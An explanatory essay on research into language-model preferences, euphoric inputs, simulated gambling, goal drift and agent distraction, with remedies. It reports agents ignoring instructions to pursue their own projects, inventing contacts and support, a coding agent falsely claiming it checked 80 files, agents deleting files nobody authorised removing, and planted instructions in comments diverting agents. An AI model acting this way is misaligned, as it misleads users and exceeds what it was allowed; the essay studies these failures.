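A language model can write that it loves chess and, a moment later, that it has no preferences at all. One way to get firmer evidence is to force a choice. An experimenter describes two experiences, such as an hour of crossword puzzles and an hour of invoices, and the model has to pick one. After many choices between different pairs, the experimenter gives each experience a number, called its utility, and adjusts the numbers until they match the choices as closely as possible. In a common version of this method, the probability that the model picks A over B is

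$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities. If the model picks crosswords 73% of the time, the utilities differ by about 1. Adding 5 to both would predict exactly the same choices, so the numbers can show that a model prefers crosswords to invoices, but not that it likes the one or dislikes the other. For that, the experimenter needs other evidence about where zero lies.

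Another method is to ask the model to rate itself. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested how stable such ratings are by giving four models a 42-item questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, with total scores from 42 to 294. Claude Opus 4's average total rose from 178 to 204 when they asked it to put its answers in a code block, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's rose from 210 to 253 when they put an unrelated fictional conversation before each question. The answers were mostly consistent with one another within each version of the test, but because self-reports can change with formatting, they are a poor guide to what a model will do at work.

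A stronger test makes the choice require effort or sacrifice, as when researchers make animals push open a heavy door to reach food. *Scientific American* describes how researchers adapted this idea for nine language models, and *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) sets out the game they used. The model was told to score as many points as possible, but either the best-scoring option came with a pain penalty or a lower-scoring option came with a pleasure reward. The points, pain and pleasure existed only in the game's description.

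*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a pattern to a model's internal activity that may correspond to something like pain, and provided a button that removed it. They then made the alternatives to pressing the button more and more valuable. In some trials the button did nothing, which let them check whether the model stopped pressing only after the pattern was actually removed. They first had to retrain the models, which otherwise kept replying that an AI feels no pain, so the results may not apply to the public versions.

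A preference could distract an agent only if it affected behaviour outside the experiment. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) includes such an effect among its three tests for whether a model has a state resembling wellbeing. The other two are whether different measures of the state agree, and whether a model retrained to change the state still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history.

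Tagliabue and Dung say they are measuring preferences rather than conscious experience. A model could leave its work for a favourite subject without feeling anything, and having feelings would not necessarily lead it to do so.

### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung also built a virtual environment in which three models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, could choose what to read. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 most often chose consciousness and understanding when asked what they would like most, while Sonnet 3.7 favoured AI and creativity. Games were not among any model's ten most common themes.

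The environment had four rooms off a hallway, each with 20 letters from imaginary users. One room held letters about the model's favourite subjects, one held coding problems, one held repetitive tasks such as making lists, and one held criticism and belittling remarks. After a tour of all four, the model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. It automatically replied to every letter it read.

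Each model had ten sessions of each of three kinds. In the first kind, it explored freely. In the second, it had to pay to enter a room once it had read four letters. It received 200 coins to spend, and entry cost 20 coins for the favourite room, 10 for the coding or repetitive room, and 2 for the critical room. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room instead, with 2 for the favourite room, 10 for the coding or repetitive room, and 20 for the critical room. The table shows the average number of letters each model read per session in the favourite room and then in the critical room.

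| Model | Free exploration | Rooms cost coins | Rooms earn coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and about 4 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.7 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 kept reading more from its favourite room than from any other, even when each visit cost 18 coins more, or earned 18 fewer, than a visit to the critical room. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when it explored freely, but switched to the critical room when that paid best. Sonnet 3.7 had hardly any preference. It repeatedly entered and left the best-paying room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

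Sonnet 4 still chose about a quarter of its letters from its favourite room despite a tenfold difference in price. Tagliabue and Dung infer a strong preference, arguing that such a difference should have reduced visits almost to nothing. But the price hardly limited visits, because the 200 coins paid for ten visits to the most expensive room and a single visit gave access to all its letters. Opus 4 had at least 128 coins left at the end of every session with a recorded balance.

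The counts also cover whole sessions, including the four letters the model read before coins were introduced. When rooms earned coins, Sonnet 4 read about ten letters per session and usually began in its favourite room. It could therefore have read all of its favourite letters, an average of 2.5 per session, before there was any reward to give up.

Another difficulty is that the model could spend coins only on entering rooms, and when rooms paid it to enter, the coins had no use at all. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they don't know what the coins meant to the models. They also consider the objection that a model going in and out of a room is choosing between amounts of money, not between money and letters. They reply that all the models should then have behaved alike, whereas Opus 4 often agonised over the coins and Sonnet 3.7 just collected them. This is reasonable, but the models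 could also have behaved differently because they differed in ability. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 did not grasp that it could stay in a room after paying once.

The coding room most resembled a workplace. During free exploration, Opus 4 read more than twice as many letters about its favourite subjects as coding problems, and Sonnet 4 read three times as many. These models therefore seem to prefer philosophy to programming when they are free to choose. But the instructions described the model only as an AI agent reading letters and did not assign it to any room. A model that chooses philosophy under these conditions may still finish a program that a customer has asked for.

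Some of the behaviour looked more like neglect. Opus 4 spent much of its time in the hallway or in rooms writing reflections when it could have been reading. In one session it decided that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins", stopped visiting rooms and then complained that it was overthinking. Sonnet 4 often stopped reading after about ten minutes and wrote one philosophical diary entry after another. However, the program encouraged reflection unusually often, by inviting a diary entry every 30 seconds.

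### What one model likes doing

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety studied preferences on a larger scale in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). Richard Ren and colleagues measured what they call functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They compared the models' choices between experiences with the models' ratings of their own state from 1 to 7, and with behaviour such as ending a conversation early.

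The ranking of activities that the researchers published comes from a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has a zero point that separates experiences the model treats as good from those it treats as bad. These are some of the scores the Center for AI Safety gives:

| Activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing good news | +2.30 |
| Intellectual and creative work | +1.32 |
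| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 |
| Playing a user's girlfriend or boyfriend | −0.29 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Producing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| Facing an attempt to bypass its safety training | −1.63 |

Most ordinary office work scores above zero, so the ranking gives little reason to expect this model to avoid it. Games are not on the published list, and the closest entry to entertainment is romantic role-play, which scores about as low as tedious tasks. Creative work scores 1.65 points more than tedious work, so if the model ever did abandon a long, dull job, it might well write a story instead.

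As with the letters, the model had no job to abandon in these simulated conversations, and choosing the more pleasant option cost it nothing.

The conversation-ending tool tests an action that has an actual effect. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, models used the tool significantly more often in very negative conversations, and larger models did so more. This is evidence that a model's dislikes can make it leave a conversation, which would be serious if the conversation were its job. But leaving an unpleasant conversation is different from leaving work to play a game. Tedious tasks also scored only slightly below zero, far above the attempts to bypass safety training, which the model disliked most.

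Larger models also had a higher share of clearly negative experiences than smaller models from the same company. This resembles the earlier finding that more capable models tend to avoid tedious work more, but larger models may just be better at recognising harmful requests.

One objection is that the models only imitate how people talk about pleasure and boredom. The researchers reply that the different measures agree more closely as models grow, which they take as a sign of a common underlying property, but a larger model might simply be a more consistent imitator. Even a copied dislike of tedious work could change what an agent does, so for distraction, the source of the dislike matters less than whether it outweighs the model's training to finish what people ask for. That cannot be determined from a ranking of activities.

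### Images made to be preferred

Ren and colleagues also tried to make the most attractive inputs they could, which they call euphorics, or AI drugs. Some are text, including one trained for the model Qwen 2.5 72B that describes sunlight through leaves, freshly baked bread and the company of good friends. In settings the researchers call contrived, models chose such a text over saving a human life. These choices were hypothetical, and the models gave up nothing by making them.

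A program can generate images that a model prefers by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting each pixel to increase the model's preference. With Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, which takes both text and pictures, the image's preference score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after around 75 adjustments and levelled off near +4.5. To people the result still looks like coloured static, but models described such images as kittens, smiling faces or a garden with deer. When a model ranked them alongside 644 written descriptions, they came above at least 97% of those descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

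The argument about superstimuli assumed that an artificial input could attract a model more than anything it would normally encounter. The images show that such inputs can exist, but an image made for one model has little or no effect on another. A website therefore could not attract every agent with the same picture, and an ordinary video game is unlikely to contain the right pattern of pixels by accident.

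In the most striking experiment, the researchers gave a model four options that looked the same. One led to a euphoric image, one to a natural image that the model liked, one to a natural image that it disliked, and one to an image optimised to be as unattractive as possible. The model had to learn by trial and error which was which. It tried each option once in the first four rounds and then chose freely, for 100 rounds in all. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the models chose the euphoric option this often:

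| Model | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Choosing at random | 25% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation. If all 100 choices were random, the count for any one option would have a standard deviation of about 4.3, so even 61 would be more than eight standard deviations above the expected 25. The highest possible count was 97, because the first four rounds included one visit to each of the other three options.

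The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior". The models did repeatedly return to the image, but addiction in people also involves continuing despite harm, and returning to the image had no penalty. The other options offered only different pictures, so the models had no work to neglect.

The result also depends on the training more than it appears to. The program had shaped the images so that the model would prefer them in forced comparisons. Once the model has seen what each option delivers, choosing among the options is close to making the same comparison again. The experiment also shows that the model can remember which option led to the image and use that knowledge to get another. An agent that sought out distractions would need this ability, but it would also have to prefer the image to continuing with its task.

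In the same study, euphorics caused no meaningful drop in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and programming. The models could still do the tasks with an extremely attractive input in front of them. This is some evidence against distraction, though a model that already has the image doesn't need to leave its task to get it. A harder test would make the model stop work to get each new image.

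The researchers also tested whether the images could influence how models responded to unsafe requests. They offered a model a euphoric image as a reward for complying or threatened it with an unattractive one. Compliance was highest with the reward and lowest with the threat, but the differences were usually at most 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. The researchers suggest that safety training still takes priority over the models' preferences, but warn that this could change as models act more independently. If training to finish tasks has similar priority, the same images would rarely distract an agent from its work, but nobody has shown this.

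### Models at a slot machine

Gambling keeps many people from their work, and some language models also gamble badly. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could bet or stop at every turn. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average gain on each dollar was

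$$0.3 \times 3 - 1 = -0.10$$

A player who wanted to keep as much money as possible should never have bet. Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chose how much to bet, from $5 to $100. Under each betting rule, the researchers ran 50 games with each of 32 versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,600 games per model.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, chosen stake | Average rounds, fixed stake | Average rounds, chosen stake |
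|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Bankruptcy rates were low with a fixed stake partly because a player with $100 needs at least ten $10 bets to lose it all, and the models usually stopped before then. When they could choose the stake, models went bankrupt in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash bet about $45 a round and often went bankrupt within a few rounds. Claude 3.5 Haiku bet less than half as much per round but played more than five times as long as it had with a fixed stake. Haiku's behaviour is more relevant to distraction, because a model that loses everything quickly can soon return to work.

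Lee and colleagues tested whether larger bets alone explained the result by giving three of the models the same maximum bet under both rules. With a maximum of $70, the models went bankrupt in about 7% of games when they had to bet the maximum every round and in 53% when they could choose any bet up to it, even though they bet much less per round when they could choose.

In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the experimenters set a stake of $70, 5% when it chose a stake once and kept it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could change its stake, it played about 16 rounds. The bankruptcies seem to come from decisions made after losing, when a human gambler would be tempted to win the money back.

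The researchers found a related effect in a second game, in which models chose between safe and losing investments. When models were asked to set their own targets, the bankruptcy rate roughly doubled, from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their targets during play in 25 to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated outright. An agent that plans to stop at a certain score might therefore keep playing after reaching it.

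None of this shows that the models would leave a job to gamble. The instructions placed them in a slot machine game where they could only bet or end the game. A model might keep betting because it thought playing was its task. Lee and colleagues say they use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices, not a craving. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would play.

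The researchers also tested whether the models were copying a gambler by adding to the instructions an example game in which the player raised the stakes. The example increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so it is unlikely that the models simply continued a pattern they had just read. They could still have learned how gamblers behave from stories and news reports in their training text, which this test would not detect.

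Telling a model to maximise its final balance did not close the gap between the two betting rules, but explicitly telling it to maximise expected value narrowed the gap in every model given that instruction. An instruction about how to judge a bet should have made little difference if the models had kept playing because they were strongly attracted to the game. At least some of the losses therefore look like the result of poor reasoning about what to do next, which can keep an agent in a game even if it doesn't particularly like games.

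## How language-model agents with a task lose track of it

In August 2025, the organisers of the AI Village told seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that the agents worked three hours a day for five days and won nothing, largely because they misread the screen and made errors with the controls. Two OpenAI models also neglected the games for office work, although an agent drawn to games should have had no trouble sticking to this task.

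o3 spent nearly the whole week on the search for a missing spreadsheet that it later continued in its free time. It believed it had worked on this "environment matrix" before the contest, and looked through its Google Drive and browser history for a document that probably never existed. GPT-5 played Minesweeper about as well as random clicking would, and gave a day and a half of its five days to a scoresheet for the contest. It entered little useful data, then struggled to share the document with the other agents.

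o3 meets the definition of distraction. On the first day, the organisers noticed that it was off topic and told it to follow the goal. It played one session of 2048, announced that it would go on playing, and went straight back to spreadsheets for the rest of the week. So it knew what the task was and could do at least some of it. GPT-5's case is less clear, because a scoresheet has something to do with a contest, but nobody had asked for one and it did not help GPT-5 complete a game.

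Binksmith suggests two reasons for o3's behaviour. First, its memory was full of old to-do items about the spreadsheet, which it never removed, even after adding the new goal. Second, it had a habitual role, having named itself custodian of the master scoresheet when the agents earlier designed their own benchmark. In a contest to run the most profitable online shop, o3 went several days without opening a shop and instead gave the other agents technical support, much of it invented, until the organisers reminded it of the goal.

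The Village runs one copy of each model with one memory, so its results can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could give o3's memory to a different model and give o3 an empty memory. If the new model started looking for the spreadsheet, the to-do items would be the cause. If o3 found some other spreadsheet to work on, the cause would more likely be a habit from training.

### Later models in the Village

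The AI Village review of 2025 reports that agents from early in the year often became distracted within minutes or hours, while those from late in the year tended to stay on task longer. For example, o3 regularly abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 had not done so. The later agents still often became less effective once they had done the most obvious work.

The organisers describe their results as existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. The early and late models did not face the same conditions, because the goals changed every few weeks and the organisers lengthened the working day and stopped people from chatting with the agents. The agents also distracted one another. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the others believed it existed, and each lost more than eight hours.

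Newer models have also avoided the task in new ways. During a charity fundraiser in 2026, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what was going on. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares this to refreshing your inbox to avoid being assigned new work.

### What old notes cost at Google

Google's study of coding agents covers far more cases than the Village, and under ordinary working conditions. Saccone and Garikapati chose old bug notes because each one cites a numbered bug report. This meant they could sort millions of sessions automatically by checking whether the bug was still open and whether the developer had mentioned it.

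Of the sessions in which an agent read files, 13% exposed it to at least one such note. If each exposed session contained one encounter, the 6% of encounters that led to action and the 83% of those that were unrequested put the share of file-reading sessions with an unrequested detour at

$$0.13 \times 0.06 \times 0.83 \approx 0.0065$$

or about one in 150. The detours were rare but expensive. Besides the 70% more steps, sessions with one used 77% more tokens and kept the developer waiting 105% longer.

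A simple comparison of sessions with and without detours would exaggerate the cost. An agent with a hard task reads more files, so it meets more old notes, and it would have needed more steps anyway. Saccone and Garikapati therefore used a fixed-effects regression, which gives each developer a separate baseline. A common form is

$$\log(\text{steps}_i) = \beta\,\text{detour}_i + \alpha_{\text{developer}(i)} + \alpha_{\text{task type}(i)} + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

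where $\text{detour}_i$ is 1 if session $i$ contained a detour and 0 if it did not, each $\alpha$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains unexplained. In this form, 70% more steps corresponds to $\beta = \ln 1.7$, about 0.53. A developer who always sets long tasks raises their own baseline and leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

The regression also controlled for the complexity of the code, the class of model, the number of files the agent read, the length of the first request and the step at which the note appeared. The uncertainty estimates accounted for similarities between sessions from the same developer. But the regression could not control for unrecorded factors, such as whether the agent was already lost, which might make it more likely both to take up an old bug and to need more steps. Hiding the notes from a random half of sessions would show how much of the extra work they cause.

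In one session, an agent investigating one problem spent several steps on an unrelated bug that someone had fixed in 2023. Of the detours into bugs that were still open, 61% involved only looking up the bug, and the other 39% involved editing code.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund, with each step covering one quarter of trading. The instructions gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some shares had high profits and high emissions, and the rest had low profits and low emissions, so the agent could not maximise profits and minimise emissions at the same time.

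During the run, the agent received news of competitors' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and technical questions on unrelated subjects. None of these told it to change its goal. If it began to buy the wrong shares, it also received news articles praising its strategy. The drift score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into shares that suited its goal, without pressure and with it. An agent that invests 80% correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

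With an ordinary statement of the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most when the goal was profit. Some of this drift may have been misplaced helpfulness rather than forgetfulness, since a fund manager who hears from angry stakeholders might reasonably conclude that the fund's priorities have changed. Arike and colleagues found that emails worked best when they presented the change as a way to help someone, such as pension funds.

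In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. But after 64 quarters and with added pressure, it often failed to sell the high-emission shares it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction.

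### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. When the goal was profit, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to it for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Each received the full record of the earlier trading and continued for ten quarters with the same instructions.

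In another test, the same model first pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The table shows how the models behaved.

| Model | Taking over a drifted run | After the goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal consistently | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
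| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Mostly switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Usually drifted to some extent | Did not switch |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Did not switch |

A model's resistance to pressure therefore did not predict how it would behave when given a misleading record. Models recovered more easily when Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while other messages urged it to treat the sickest first. In the version with pressure throughout, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. These experiments used only five or ten runs per condition,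 and stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested.

### How text diverts an agent

At each step, a language model reads text that includes its instructions, its notes, the files it has opened and a record of what it has done so far. Developers mark the instructions as more important, but the model still has to infer which parts of the remaining text call for action. An old note such as "fix this" looks like an instruction, even if a programmer wrote it years ago for a colleague.

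Text is more likely to divert an agent if it looks like part of the job. Mavali and colleagues varied how closely their planted instructions matched the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of instructions unrelated to the task, 68% of those that fitted only the surrounding files and 50% of those closely related to the task. In a comparison of hiding places, agents carried out about half of the instructions in source-code comments and nearly three-quarters of those in data files. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Mavali and colleagues placed their instructions beside information the agent needed. Google's agents acted on far fewer of the old notes they came across.

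The first step of a detour makes the next one more likely. If an agent opens an old bug report, the report becomes part of the text it reads, along with the search results and files that follow. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* found that models often kept acting without a task description when the situation suggested an obvious next move, and a half-finished investigation suggests one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal through actions that may each seem reasonable.

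Arike and colleagues tested what in the record causes the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking quarters with a single meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They also kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

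An agent can also lose its goal, and *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In commitment drift, the goal is no longer in the text the model reads. In binding drift, the goal and the object it concerns are both in the text, but the model no longer connects them. The model that correctly said it had to put two cellphones in a safe, and then put one in a drawer, seems to show binding drift.

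Commitment drift becomes more likely as a run gets longer, because an agent's working text has a limited length and the agent or its software must repeatedly summarise it. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a particular instruction. After 20 summaries, the chance that it survives is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

In the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept blaming its own misclicks on faulty software, so the organisers told it to assume that errors were its own. This helped for a while, but after many rewrites of its memory the instruction had lost its meaning, and the old behaviour returned. A summary can also distort a note. Gemini 3.1 had listed some online discussions to avoid because the agents there were only talking to themselves. According to Tekofsky, in a later version of its memory this had become a warning that the same discussions could cause "context collapse within the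 simulation".

An agent is less likely to lose track of an item it works on every day, since each session produces new notes about it. This may be how o3's missing spreadsheet outlasted the goal of playing games. An agent can also have the right information in memory and fail to use it. *When Does Memory Help?*, a 2026 evaluation of agents' long-term memory, found 55 difficult cases in which one system had retrieved the correct, up-to-date value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (2026), a test built from 400 scenarios with outdated memories, likewise found that a model could recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the new information.

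### Eagerness to fix things

Training is a likely reason that agents try to solve problems they notice, since developers reward coding agents for fixing bugs and a bug note resembles the tasks they trained on. Nobody has tested this directly by changing the training and counting how often agents leave their tasks.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given harmless requests would do things the user had not authorised. In one case, when asked to tidy a folder, three of the four agent products deleted the rubbish and an old file that held the only copy of some passwords. The agents overreached while doing the task rather than getting distracted from it, but the same readiness to act could lead an agent to work on an unrelated bug.

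The software around the model affected how often it overstepped more than the choice of model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs through the coding assistant Claude Code, and in 1.1% through OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Training alone cannot explain how often agents overstep, since a model may be equally inclined to act in both programs but have to ask first in one of them.

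### Boredom, liking and laziness

A bored agent should leave repetitive work for something different, but o3 left a week of varied games and spent days searching for the same document. Mavali and colleagues' results also count against boredom as a general explanation, because instructions that resembled the agents' current work diverted them most easily. In the investment fund, agents found it harder to change course the longer they had been doing the same thing.

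Another experiment by Arike and colleagues helps show whether the agents stayed with profitable shares because they liked profit or because of the record of their earlier trades. At the end of the profit-seeking phase, the researchers erased the agent's working text but kept its instructions and shares. A longer profit-seeking phase then no longer led to more drift. A taste for profit acquired in training would have survived the erasure, because it would be in the model's parameters. The record therefore seems to have been responsible.

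o3 may like spreadsheets. Binksmith writes that it "seems to really love spreadsheets", and it returned to them during several goals. GPT-5, another OpenAI model with a separate memory, did the same. The two models may share a trained preference for such documents, or they may have learned that organised records are part of doing a job well.

Agents can leave a task unfinished without being distracted from it. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that a user asked Claude Code to check 80 files one by one. It said it had checked them all but had opened only 11. Boredom might lead a person to abandon such a job, but the agent did not turn to something else when it stopped. Nolan's sources blame incentives. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, says that developers train models to be concise because long answers cost money, and that models trained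 too hard in this direction do less than people ask. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also points to pressure to save computing time, and regards such shortcuts as a form of reward hacking.

### Long tasks in late 2026

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that current agents can stay on task. Agents built three-dimensional browser games from scratch, in runs that lasted hours and averaged about 1,000 calls to the model. The software condensed each agent's working text several times during the run. A language model then reviewed a sample of actions from each quarter of the run and judged whether they still served the task.

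Over full runs, 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled actions served the task, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Excluding breaches of working rules, such as starting to write code when told only to plan, raises Kimi's figure to 99.3%. On the largest projects, Kimi was most often off task in the first quarter of the run, when 84.5% of its actions served the goal, compared with 96.2% in the last quarter, which is the opposite of what gradual drift would produce.

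These agents also had access to a game for hours. They had to play it to test it, so the reviewer would have counted playing as work and might not have noticed an agent that played longer than it needed to. A reviewer checking a sample of actions could also miss a short detour. Still, an agent that left its task for days, as o3 did, would have scored far lower. The workspace also started empty, so it contained no notes or unfinished work from an earlier job.

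Agents do worse when they switch between unfinished tasks. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of model and software on 200 programming tasks. In one version, the agent received all the requests for a task in a row. In the other, it had to work on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between requests. Each task had its own folder, and every request named the folder to use. Switching lowered agents' completion rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, with drops of 6 to 15 points for individual agents. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks, and others lost track of what they had already done.

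The agents switched because they were instructed to, so the switching was not itself a distraction. The sessions with switching were also longer, which could explain part of the drop in performance. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) controlled for length in a related experiment where a simulated user replaced or withdrew earlier requests. Performance fell much less in conversations with the same number of turns but no such changes. The agents often correctly left withdrawn requests out of the final answer, but a common mistake in one set of tests was putting a new value in the wrong place. Outdated text can therefore hurt an agent's performance even when the agent does not act on it.

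### Remedies

Stating the goal more forcefully helped in the investment fund. When Arike and colleagues added a sentence beginning "your one and only goal is to maximize profits", the models hardly drifted under pressure alone, but they still drifted when they had to change course after a long first phase. Menon and colleagues made the instructions more explicit about using the whole budget, including money already invested. This largely stopped GPT-5 mini from drifting when it took over a run that had already drifted, but made little difference to most of the other models. o3's reminder worked for one session.

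Telling the agent what it may do can also help. When Qu and colleagues did this in 76 selected scenarios, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped fell from 17.1% to zero with the model GLM-4.6, and from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set of scenarios with more varied requests and files, the reduction with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

Google instead removed the source of the distraction by building agents that look for notes about fixed or abandoned bugs. The agents check the history of the bug and the code, sometimes over many years, to make sure the note no longer serves a purpose. In six months they removed thousands of notes, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposed deletions. Saccone and Garikapati do not report whether detours became less common afterwards. Deleting these notes would not prevent the larger group of detours,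 which lead to bugs that are still open.

Developers can also control what the agent reads at each step. Chang and colleagues added a program that selects the parts of the record relevant to the current task and keeps a short summary of its progress. When the coding assistant OpenCode had to switch between tasks, this program raised its completion rate by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

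Summaries can mislead an agent, as Gemini's notes showed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) had agents draw lessons from a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks. Agents that merged the lessons from all the tasks so far finished 203 points behind agents that drew lessons only from the current one. Merging tended to remove the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice for one task misled the agent on another.

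In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had agents keep records of past tasks but discard the lessons. An agent could draw fresh guidance from the records for each new task, and it discarded that guidance when it finished. The researchers compared this design with seven others, using three models in a simulated household, an online shop and a science laboratory. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and setting. With Qwen3-Coder-Next in the laboratory, it succeeded in 52.6% of tasks, compared with 34.0% for an agent that stored only lessons.

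Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may still relearn a wrong lesson from the records of what it did while following that lesson. With such a memory, o3 would have lost its to-do list after every session but kept the record of its search for the spreadsheet.
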